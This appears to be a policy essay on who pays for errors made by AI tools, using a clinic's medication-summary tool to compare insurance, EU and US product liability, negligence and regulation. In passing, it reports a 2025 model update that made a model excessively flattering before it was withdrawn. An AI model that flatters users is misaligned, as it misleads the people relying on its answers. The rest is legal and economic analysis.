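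*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, warns that insured users may give agents riskier work. If insurance covered every loss and the developer paid nothing, the developer would also spend too little on safety, so the paper argues that developers should keep some of the liability. An insurer that charges everyone the same price also faces Akerlof's adverse selection problem. Low-risk users find the premium too high and leave, so the insurer has to raise it for those who remain.

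Insurance works best when losses are independent, because high losses for some customers are then offset by low losses for others. A fault in an AI tool can instead cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose all 1,000 clinics use tool A and the insurer collects $200 million a year to cover about 2,000 claims. A faulty update that raises the error rate tenfold for one month would add 1,500 claims, or $150 million. Signing up another 1,000 clinics would not help, since it would double the loss as well as the premiums.

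Buying tools from different developers offers only limited protection, because the tools may run on the same underlying model. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments. In 2025 one of them, OpenAI, released an update that made a model excessively flattering, and withdrew the update about a week later. Many businesses keep a backup model from another company, which helps during an outage but not if nobody notices that the main model has started making more mistakes.

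For now, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures in the underlying model, including hallucinations. This would protect insurers from a disaster, but it would also remove much of what the clinic needs from insurance. If the underlying model invented a drug, the clinic would have no cover for the error, and its premium would no longer reflect how often such errors happen. The exclusion would also be hard to apply, because without detailed logs an insurer often cannot tell whether the model or the software around it caused a mistake.

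Claims data also go out of date. A patient may sue years after a wrong dose, by which time the developer has replaced the model several times. Insurers could base premiums on tests instead, much as early nuclear insurers, who had very little accident data, employed engineers to inspect plants. Those insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout and colleagues say was roughly right. A government report at the time put the figure at one per 20,000 years. AI insurers that relied on tests would face the same problems as certifiers but, unlike certifiers, would lose money if the tests were wrong.

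### The insurance market in late 2026

Most insurance for AI errors still comes from policies that do not mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that such policies accounted for more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. This "silent" cover can compensate victims, but the premium gives a clinic no reason to choose a safer tool if the insurer never asked which tool the clinic uses.

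Insurers have started to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. One, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from cover for products and completed work. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the other two, which apply to general liability policies. One excludes the same harms and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, while the other excludes only personal and advertising injury.

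The forms define generative AI so broadly that they apply equally to a tool for appointment letters and one for medication lists. They may matter less to a clinic than to other businesses, because a patient's claim over a wrong dose would normally fall under the clinic's malpractice policy. But AI exclusions are also spreading to policies that cover professional mistakes. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including these. According to Insurance Journal, it applies even when a policyholder fails to identify content that someone else produced with AI, which would leave a user without cover for a failure it could not detect.

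Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms at Verisk, the parent company of the Insurance Services Office, said in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher's guide *What construction companies should know* says the broadest exclusion is beginning to appear on policies. US regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues.

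Lam defends exclusions on the ground that insurers might otherwise refuse to cover some businesses at all. An exclusion also makes a solvent user bear its own losses again, which restores its reason to take care. But it does not help the user learn which tool is safer, and it may leave a small clinic's patients with nobody who can compensate them.

Specialist cover could provide that information. Some insurers add AI cover to existing policies, such as cyberattack policies, and others sell separate policies for failures such as hallucinations. Trout and colleagues report limits of up to $50 million, but describe the products as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. They believe insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they cooperate, though some of the researchers would profit from that market.

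A larger policy is not in itself a sign that a user is careful. Bauer models a professional firm that promises to compensate clients for AI errors its staff fail to catch. A firm with skilled staff expects to pay less often, so the promise can distinguish it from a firm whose staff have lost their skills. If the insurer charges no more than its expected costs, the range of job sizes over which one such promise can do this is proportional to at most

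W + qK,

where W is the firm's own money at stake, K is the most the insurer will pay, and q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how skilled the staff are. With $400,000 of its own money and $2 million of cover, a firm whose insurer never inspects it gets a value of $400,000, as if it had no insurance. If audits reveal the truth half the time, the value rises to $1.4 million.

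## How current law divides liability between users and developers

Warranties and insurance policies determine who pays among the firms that sign them. A patient harmed by a wrong medication summary usually has no contract with the tool's developer and must rely on accident law. In most places the patient can sue the clinic for negligence, but that claim fails if it wasn't worthwhile for the clinic to check the summary. The patient may also have a claim against the developer under *product liability*, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. Legislators are now extending that law to software.

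### The EU's rules for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability law, makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they took every care. The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 law still covers older ones. Member states have until 9 December to adopt the rules in national law. Baird (2026) reported in September that three had finished and twelve more had drafts. A directive does not bind private firms by itself, so patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for these protections.

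Some older AI tools will still come under the new rules because, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an update that substantially modifies a product counts as putting it on the market again.

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the clinic's computers or in the cloud, and an AI developer is its manufacturer. If a small company builds a summary tool on another firm's model, and a defect in the model makes the tool defective, a patient can claim the full amount from either company. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

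A clinic that only uses the tool is not liable under the directive, though it can still be liable for negligence under national law. It may count as a manufacturer if it substantially changes the tool or builds one for its own use, for example by connecting a general-purpose chatbot to its records.

The directive does not cover information as such. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old law, a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that a wrong medication list is also just information, but this will probably fail, because the software itself produced the mistake and, under the preamble, manufacturers are responsible for harm from products they designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour.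 Courts have not yet decided when a mistake in software output counts as a product defect and when it is only wrong information.

### What counts as a defect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, given the product's purpose, presentation, foreseeable use and other circumstances. The directive does not specify an acceptable error rate, so courts will have to decide whether a tool that causes harm in one summary out of 1,000 is defective.

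Courts could treat each harmful error as a defect, like one exploding bottle in an otherwise sound batch. The developer would then owe $1 million a year for the clinic's ten errors, and would save $500,000 a year by halving them.

Alternatively, courts could judge the tool as a whole and call it defective only if it makes more errors than people should have to accept. If the limit is one harmful error in 2,000 summaries, the rate for the clinic's staff, a developer whose tool makes one in 1,000 still owes $1 million. Once it halves the errors, it owes nothing and has no reason to improve the tool further. Patients bear the remaining $500,000 unless the clinic was negligent. If courts set the limit at one in 1,000, patients bear the whole $1 million and the developer has no reason to improve the tool.

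Judged this way, "liability without fault" would work much like a negligence rule for developers. This approach seems likelier for a tool that everyone knows is imperfect. It could also make later claims easier, because the preamble allows a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and a court might well treat a version of an AI model as such a series.

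Developers cannot avoid liability by telling customers to check everything. Under the directive's preamble, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a developer should foresee such lapses in busy staff who read one plausible summary after another. A contract cannot limit the developer's liability to the patient. But this ban protects only the injured person, so the directive does not stop a developer from requiring the clinic by contract to reimburse it for what it pays the patient.

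A developer can defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The developer's own knowledge does not matter. The defence is unlikely to work for invented or outdated entries in a summary, because such errors are well known and a large enough test would reveal how often they happen.

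If the clinic was careless too, the developer still owes the patient the full amount. It can seek part of the money from the clinic under national law, but it bears the loss if the clinic cannot pay. This resembles Hay and Spier's proposal that manufacturers cover whatever damages users cannot pay.

### What the patient has to prove

The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The evidence could include internal tests of the tool's error rate, which the clinic never saw. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the tool was defective.

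A court also presumes a defect if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The malfunction rule will probably not help much with an old prescription that looked exactly like a current one.

A further presumption is better suited to AI. If a patient would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, for instance because they would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, they have to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The developer can then try to prove otherwise.

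Even this may not be enough when the illness itself could explain the injury. In the earlier example, bad summaries harmed ten of the 50 patients, so each patient has a 20 per cent chance of having been harmed by the tool. A court would probably not call that likely. If it did, and the developer could not rebut the presumption, the developer would owe all 50 patients a total of $5 million for $1 million of harm.

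The best evidence may also be in the clinic's files, which contain the AI's drafts and the versions that staff signed. The directive's disclosure rules apply to the patient and the defendant, so if the patient sues only the developer, national rules determine whether the clinic has to hand over its records.

Patients normally have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. These fairly generous limits do not help a patient who never suspects that the summary was at fault.

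### Harms the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability on their own. A client who loses a lawsuit because an AI tool invented a court decision would therefore have no claim against the developer under the directive, and neither would a job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool.

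People with such claims have to rely on other laws, which often require them to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove. A draft from the Council of the European Union describes common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof in fault-based claims. Courts could have ordered developers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025, according to Law360.

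The proposal would have done little for a patient harmed by an error that the clinic could not detect. It would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the harm, but the patient would still have needed to show some fault, and a clinic is not at fault if it had no worthwhile check to make. The proposal's withdrawal matters more for errors that users could have caught.

### Negligence and AB 316 in the United States

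In the US, state law governs most accident claims. Under California's general rule, which is typical, people are responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law applies to both the clinic and the developer, but makes neither strictly liable. The clinic can no longer defend itself by saying that the software made the decision, but FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The clinic can still argue that it took ordinary care because no reasonable check would have found the error, or that the developer was to blame.

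Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It will probably matter most for AI agents that act without anyone approving each step, since a company might otherwise claim that nobody was at fault for an agent's action. AB 316 does not change the outcome for the clinic's undetectable error.

### When software is a product in US law

US courts have not fully settled whether product liability applies to software. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after using an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A wrong medication list looks more like a software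 failure than an expression of ideas, but a developer could dispute this.

If the tool is a product, the patient must still show that it was defective. Florida courts use two tests, described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal over a fatal crash. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility test*, the patient must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk and show that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

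The first test is hard to apply to a medication summary because few patients have expectations about software they never see. The second is more promising. For the clinic, linking each drug to its source and checking the result would cost $9 per summary and prevent $50 of expected harm. A patient could therefore argue that the tool was defective because it lacked these links.

Because the clinic cannot detect the errors, it is protected from a negligence claim, but the patient can base a claim against the developer on the same fact. If no affordable design would make the errors rarer or easier to see, however, the tool may pass the risk-utility test, leaving the patient with no claim against either the clinic or the developer.

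### Two approaches to automated driving

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury blamed both a user and a developer for the same accident. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, through Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

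Midpage (2025) records that the court dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, but let claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features:

- a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane

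In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67 per cent responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the award against Tesla was $243 million. It consisted of $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. Three state attorneys general have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems died in committee in March.

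The Chamber of Commerce argues in its brief that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that extra automatic braking could cause other crashes by reacting to obstacles that are not there. It also warns that such verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety technology. This warning deserves some weight, since a driver-assistance feature can save lives and still cause an occasional accident. But a system that does most of the driving also makes it easier for people to stop watching the road. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

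McGee could have seen the SUV if he had looked up, whereas a clinician may be unable to detect a wrong medication list. The verdict is still relevant to clinics because the jury held a developer partly responsible even though the user had been plainly careless. A developer whose tool encourages staff to sign summaries without reading them could face a similar argument.

The developer's share of fault also determines how much it pays. Tesla's $42.6 million in compensation was 33 per cent of the total of about $129 million. Under the EU directive, if the car was defective, Tesla would have had to compensate the victims for their full loss, as a court there measured it, even though McGee was careless. Tesla would then have had to try to recover his share.

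The United Kingdom takes a different approach to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not guilty of an offence for how the car drives while its self-driving system is in control. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over if the car gives proper notice. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027.

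That immunity concerns criminal law. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims, who do not have to prove that the driver was careless or the car defective. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Tesla's driver had to supervise a system that did much of the driving, but British law will not require people to supervise a car that the government has approved as self-driving. A similar rule for the clinic would let staff rely on an approved summary tool without checking each line, and would make the clinic's insurer compensate the patient. The developer's incentive to reduce errors would then depend on whether insurers could recover that compensation from the developer, and on how much the tool's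 error rate affected the premiums they charged.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that two U.S. senators introduced that September, would establish that AI systems are products. PolicySoup lists it as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, or breaking an express promise about the product, and strictly liable for selling a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Claims could cover financial and reputational harm, so the lawyer's client who has no claim under the EU directive might have one under the bill.

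A patient who alleged a design defect would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. But a court could infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and a defect was at least part of the cause. This would help patients harmed by AI systems whose failures nobody can explain, though they would still have to show that their illness was not the only cause.

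The rule on warnings could make hidden quality less of a problem because it would require developers to give users enough information about foreseeable risks, except those that are "open and obvious" to an ordinary user. A developer might say that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, but a clinic could know this and still wrongly believe that the error rate is one in 100,000. A court could reasonably expect the developer to disclose the true rate if the developer knew it.

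Users, which the bill calls deployers, would be liable in the developer's place or alongside it only in limited cases, such as when they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. They could also have to pay whatever the developer would have owed if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If a solvent developer is already in the lawsuit and the user did nothing to become liable in its own right, the court would have to dismiss the user on request.

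This is nearly the reverse of Hay and Spier's rule, because the user pays when the developer cannot. It would give the clinic a reason to avoid a start-up with no assets or insurance, and the clinic can check for those much more easily than it can find out a tool's error rate. But it could also ruin a small clinic over a defect the clinic could not detect.

The bill would also invalidate contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to users. It would override state law only where the two conflict, so a patient could probably still sue the clinic for malpractice if it skipped a worthwhile check. Without the risk of such a suit, the clinic would have little financial reason to check.

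### The clinic's error under each set of rules

Suppose a patient can show that an AI summary listed the wrong dose and that the dose caused $100,000 of harm. Suppose also that no check worth its cost would have found the error.

| Rules | Who pays | What the patient must also prove | Whose behaviour could change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU directive | The developer | That the tool was defective, with help from presumptions | The developer's |
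| Negligence, including under AB 316 | Usually nobody | That the clinic took too little care | The clinic's, if it had a useful precaution available |
| US product liability | The developer, if the tool is a defective product | Often that a reasonable alternative design existed | The developer's |
| AI LEAD Act, if Congress passes it | The developer, or the clinic if the developer cannot pay | Much the same, though a court may infer the defect | The developer's, and the clinic's choice of supplier |
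| The UK's rule for self-driving cars, if it applied to clinics | The clinic's insurer | Nothing more | The insurer's, and through it the clinic's and developer's |

The clinic may change how much it uses the tool even when the developer pays for the harm, because a developer that charges by the summary will pass that cost on in its price. If the law leaves the loss with patients, the price won't include it.

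In practice, many patients will never show that the summary was wrong. Suppose the developer has 100 customers like the clinic, each using the tool for all 10,000 summaries, and has to pay for every harmful error that somebody traces. If a fifth of harms lead to payment, halving the errors would save the developer $10 million a year, so it would still make the $4 million improvement. In New York, only 1.53 per cent of negligent injuries led to a claim, let alone a payment. At that rate, halving the errors would save the developer at most about $765,000 a year, so it would not make the improvement.

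## Whether user liability can replace prevention in advance

When most harms never lead to a claim, a developer may skip improvements that are well worth making. A government could require those improvements, test the tool before clinics buy it, or restrict what clinics use it for. But such rules cost money and officials can get them wrong, so the rules may be no better than a weak threat of damages.

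### Four tests for choosing between liability and regulation

In a 1984 article, Shavell compares liability with regulation using four tests: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. He argues that society's choices broadly fit these tests. Liability mainly governs ordinary accidents, while regulation governs many hazards to health and the environment.

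*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) gives examples of risks suited to liability and risks suited to regulation. Liability suits the risk from chopping down a tree in the back garden, because the person doing it knows better than any official whether the tree might hit the neighbour's garage. The neighbour will also know who did it, and the damage is usually small enough to pay for. Liability works less well for a dam, whose collapse can cause more harm than its owner could ever pay for, or for a worker's lung cancer, when nobody may know whether it came from the workplace, X-rays or natural causes. Regulation is also practical for milk pasteurisation, because officials can learn fairly easily how dairies should do it.

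Another advantage of liability is that victims do much of the investigating. Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* that this helps when victims naturally see how the harm came about, but regulation may be better when finding out takes official effort. It usually does when a patient is given a wrong medication summary.

The clinic does badly on most of these tests. It knows its patients and how much time each draft saves, but not the tool's error rate. It has $400,000 and may cause $1 million of harm a year, and few of its patients will sue.

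Liability usually costs less to run than prevention in advance because courts act only after harm. This advantage may disappear when users cannot catch errors, because the errors keep happening. Across 100 clinics, the tool makes 1,000 harmful errors a year. If a fifth lead to payment, patients receive $20 million, and by the estimates Shavell cites, legal costs are at least as high. Reviewing 3,000 summaries to measure the error rate costs about $70,000. A full approval process would cost far more, but even at a hundred times that amount, $7 million, it would cost less than the lawsuits.

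### Why using both can work better

In Shavell's 1983 model, liability and regulation each fail when used alone. Each injurer knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only how this amount varies across all injurers, so it has to set one standard of care for everyone. That standard is too strict for low-risk injurers and too lenient for high-risk ones.

Liability lets each injurer respond to its own risk, but too weakly. With s for the chance of having to pay and W for the injurer's assets, as before, the injurer chooses the care x that minimises

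x + p(x) × s × min(H, W),

when society would want it to minimise x + p(x)H.

Suppose half of all summaries come from clinics with mostly healthy patients and half from clinics with frail patients on many drugs. An unchecked summary causes $20 of expected harm at the first kind of clinic and $150 at the second. A quick check costs $6 and finds half the errors, while a thorough one costs $23 and finds 80 per cent. Counting both the check and the remaining harm, the quick check is best for healthy patients, at $16 per summary, and the thorough one is best for frail patients, at $53. The regulator cannot tell the two kinds of clinic apart. The table shows the average cost of checks and harm per summary.

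| Share of harms clinics pay for | Liability alone | Best single standard alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | $34.50 | $40.00 | $34.50, with no standard needed |
| Half | $36.50 | $40.00 | $34.50, with a quick check required |
| One in five | $50.50 | $40.00 | $40.00, with a thorough check required |

When clinics pay for half the harms, those with healthy patients skip the quick check because it costs $6 and saves them only $5 in payments. Clinics with frail patients still find the thorough check worthwhile. A regulator acting alone would have to require the thorough check everywhere, which wastes $11 on each summary for a healthy patient. If clinics are also liable, the regulator can require only the quick check, because those with frail patients will choose the thorough one to reduce the damages they pay.

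When clinics pay for only one harm in five, liability no longer leads the riskier clinics to do more than the quick check. The regulator then has to require the thorough check from everyone, and liability adds nothing to that requirement.

Shavell's example has the same pattern. Injurers could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability requires $86.12 of care. If injurers have $80,000 in assets and face a 90 per cent chance of being sued, the best standard alongside liability requires only $70 of care, and it affects only those who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If they have $60,000 in assets and face a 50 per cent chance of being sued, the best standard is again $86.12.

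An extension of the model fits AI tools particularly well. It divides the harm into a part that depends on the injurer's circumstances, which only the injurer knows, and a part common to all injurers, which only the regulator knows. A clinic, for instance, knows its patients, and a regulator that has tested the tool knows its error rate. In Shavell's example, injurers expect the common part to be $10,000, and they again have $80,000 of assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued. The best standard to set alongside liability is $70 if the common part is in fact $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. If it is zero, it is best to have no standard, because injurers overestimate the risk and already take enough care.

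The model assumes that the regulator cannot tell injurers what it knows because the information may be too complex or technical. An error rate is a single number and seems easier to convey, so publishing it might achieve some of what a standard would.

Shavell's model also assumes that care reduces risk. If checking finds only 5 per cent of errors, a rule requiring checks wastes money, whoever enforces it. The regulator would instead have to have the tool improved or limit its use.

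### The case for regulating harmful use

Some of the strongest arguments for relying on liability come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that the law punishes people who hurt others with hammers but doesn't dictate how companies make hammers. Lawmakers likewise regulated browsers and websites on the early internet but not the underlying protocols. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit them, so Perault would spend money on training prosecutors before passing new rules for developers.

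a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* makes the argument in more detail. It considers audits and impact assessments poor substitutes for punishing actual harm: "Regulating development is a bank shot; regulating harm aims straight at the target." Asking every developer whether its tool might one day help a fraudster produces a lot of paperwork, most of it about harms that never happen. Large companies can afford this more easily than start-ups, so the rules may protect established firms from competition. Like Dickinson, the guide also expects general legal rules to adapt to AI as they have to earlier technologies.

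Probably the best argument for this position, which comes from Shavell's first test, is that users know their own setting. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and no regulator can know the value of each. When the clinic was strictly liable, knew the error rate and could pay, it kept the tool for long records and stopped using it for short ones, without any official having to know the value of either use.

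However, the slogan "regulate use, not development" combines two separate choices. A government can regulate use before harm occurs, as it does with speed limits, and it can also hold developers liable afterwards. Someone who agrees with a16z that a medication list needs stricter rules than an appointment letter could still want those rules to apply before harm occurs.

Most of the firm's examples also involve people who know they are doing wrong. Someone using AI to commit fraud can avoid liability by stopping, but a clinic cannot choose to stop making an error it cannot detect.

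The guide's main proposal is to presume that users are liable for the output they prompt. A developer would be liable in some cases where it was clearly responsible, such as when it had designed the product to do wrong. The clinic prompts every summary, so it would probably be presumed liable.

The guide acknowledges that developers are better placed than users to change a tool's design, but warns that they would respond to liability by refusing whole categories of requests or giving vaguer answers. That is a serious drawback for a general chatbot that a few users try to trick into producing illegal content. It is a much smaller problem for a medication summary, where developers can respond by reducing errors or linking each drug listed to its source.

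Some of the firm's other proposals would weaken liability where it is already weakest. The guide suggests caps on damages, a deadline for claims that runs from a product's release, and a rule that each defendant pays only its own share of the harm. The deadline would exclude patients who discover an injury late, and the limit on each defendant's share would leave patients without full compensation if the clinic could not pay. But the guide also accepts that medicine may need special rules, and it would protect developers that promptly report failures to a federal agency, which could reveal hidden errors. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* goes further, calling for a national transparency standard for AI models and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks.

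In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, John Wentworth (2023) prefers liability to regulation but opposes putting it on users. He describes an aircraft that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels by mistake as they landed, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. When many people use a product, some will always be inattentive, however serious the consequences for them. Wentworth therefore wants manufacturers to pay, so that they have a reason to find such fixes without a regulator telling them to.

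A commenter on Wentworth's post distinguishes mistakes from malice. A design change is often the easiest way to prevent mistakes, because it can spare every user the effort of constant care. But a user can easily avoid deliberate misuse, while a developer trying to prevent it has to guard against people who adapt. This distinction supports applying a16z's presumption to fraud and Wentworth's rule to medication summaries.

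### The case for acting first, and what regulators may not know

The European Commission defends prevention mainly by pointing to harms that are hard to see. Its *AI Act* says existing law provides some protection but not enough, because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that the software was unfair. People do not sue over harms they don't know about, so a rule that applies before the harm occurs may be their only protection.

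The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems. These include software that sorts CVs or scores borrowers, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. The high-risk categories are mostly defined by use, so the Act does much of what a16z recommends, but its rules apply before any harm occurs.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, sets out the current timetable.

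| Date | Rules that start to apply |
| --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover |

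The high-risk duties will take effect later than the EU first planned, partly because regulators lacked the knowledge they needed. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards that developers could follow. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on how AI developers should manage quality. Meanwhile, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties, citing the late standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. It also relaxed firms' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, now requiring them only to take measures that support such learning.

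In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that these changes were largely cosmetic, that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time. People who want more prevention can also object to the delay, because until December 2027 a job applicant rejected by a biased tool has to rely mainly on older laws. The EU's new product liability rules do not cover discrimination by itself.

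A regulator's mistakes can do more damage than a single court's because its rules apply to everyone. If officials wrongly believed that a quick check found 80 per cent of errors, they might require every clinic to spend $60,000 a year to prevent $50,000 of harm. The strongest argument for prevention is therefore that a regulator can pay for tests that no small user could afford, but a regulator that writes rules without them may know less than the users it regulates.

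### Which problem each kind of rule solves

Disclosure corrects mistaken beliefs. Under the European Commission's text of Article 13 of the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must tell users how accurate the system was in tests, how accurate they can expect it to be, and what is known to affect its accuracy. A clinic that believed the error rate was one in 100,000 would learn that it was one in 1,000. If the clinic were strictly liable and paid for every harm, it would then stop using the tool for short records.

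Disclosing how often a tool fails gives a clinic no new motive to act. If a check finds 5 per cent of errors, the clinic would still owe nothing under negligence, so it would read the figure and carry on. The choice of figure also matters, because "99.9 per cent accurate" sounds reassuring but could describe a tool that harms one patient in every 1,000.

*Approval* keeps bad tools off the market, even if users are ignorant or insolvent. If a regulator rejected every tool that made more than one harmful error in 2,000 summaries, the clinic would lose its tool. Losing it is much better than using it for every record, but slightly worse than using it only for long records, which leaves society $40,000 better off.

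In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, including software that reads scans. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The rule sensibly focuses FDA review on tools whose errors clinicians cannot see. Its weakness is that clinicians may lack the time to review a recommendation even when they could in principle.

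Approval can also remove liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. This protects manufacturers from unpredictable juries, but it leaves patients with little recourse if the FDA made a mistake. Shavell notes that meeting a regulator's requirements does not generally protect a firm from liability, which fits a model where the regulatory standard is only a minimum. There is good reason to keep this general rule for AI tools that change after approval.

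Logs make harm easier to trace. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Patients normally have three years to sue under the EU's product liability rules, but a patient who links an injury to a wrong dose after a year may find that the clinic has already deleted the logs, which were the best evidence.

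*Article 26* also requires users to report serious incidents and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or basic rights. An authority that collects these reports could, like an insurer, notice patterns across many clinics, but only in errors that somebody recognised.

Human oversight duties are meant to help users catch errors. Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since a 20-hour AI course did not stop physicians from following deliberate errors in ChatGPT's output. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it,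 with exceptions for some police and border work. The second person adds little if false matches are hard to spot. For example, if each person catches 5 per cent of them, together they catch less than 10 per cent.

*Limits on use* reduce the harm an error can do, even when nobody knows the error rate. In the insurance example, a faulty update that made errors ten times as common for a month at 1,000 clinics would add 7,500 harmful errors, or $750 million of harm. If the developer had to try each update at 50 clinics for the first month, the same fault would add 375 errors, or $37.5 million. But the rule would only delay the harm unless someone compared the summaries with patients' records during that month.

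### Risks too large for anyone to pay for

Liability works worst for rare disasters. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer has $20 billion in assets. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $2 million because it cannot lose more than it has. A $10 million safety programme that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year but the developer's expected loss by only $1 million, so liability would not persuade the developer to pay for it.

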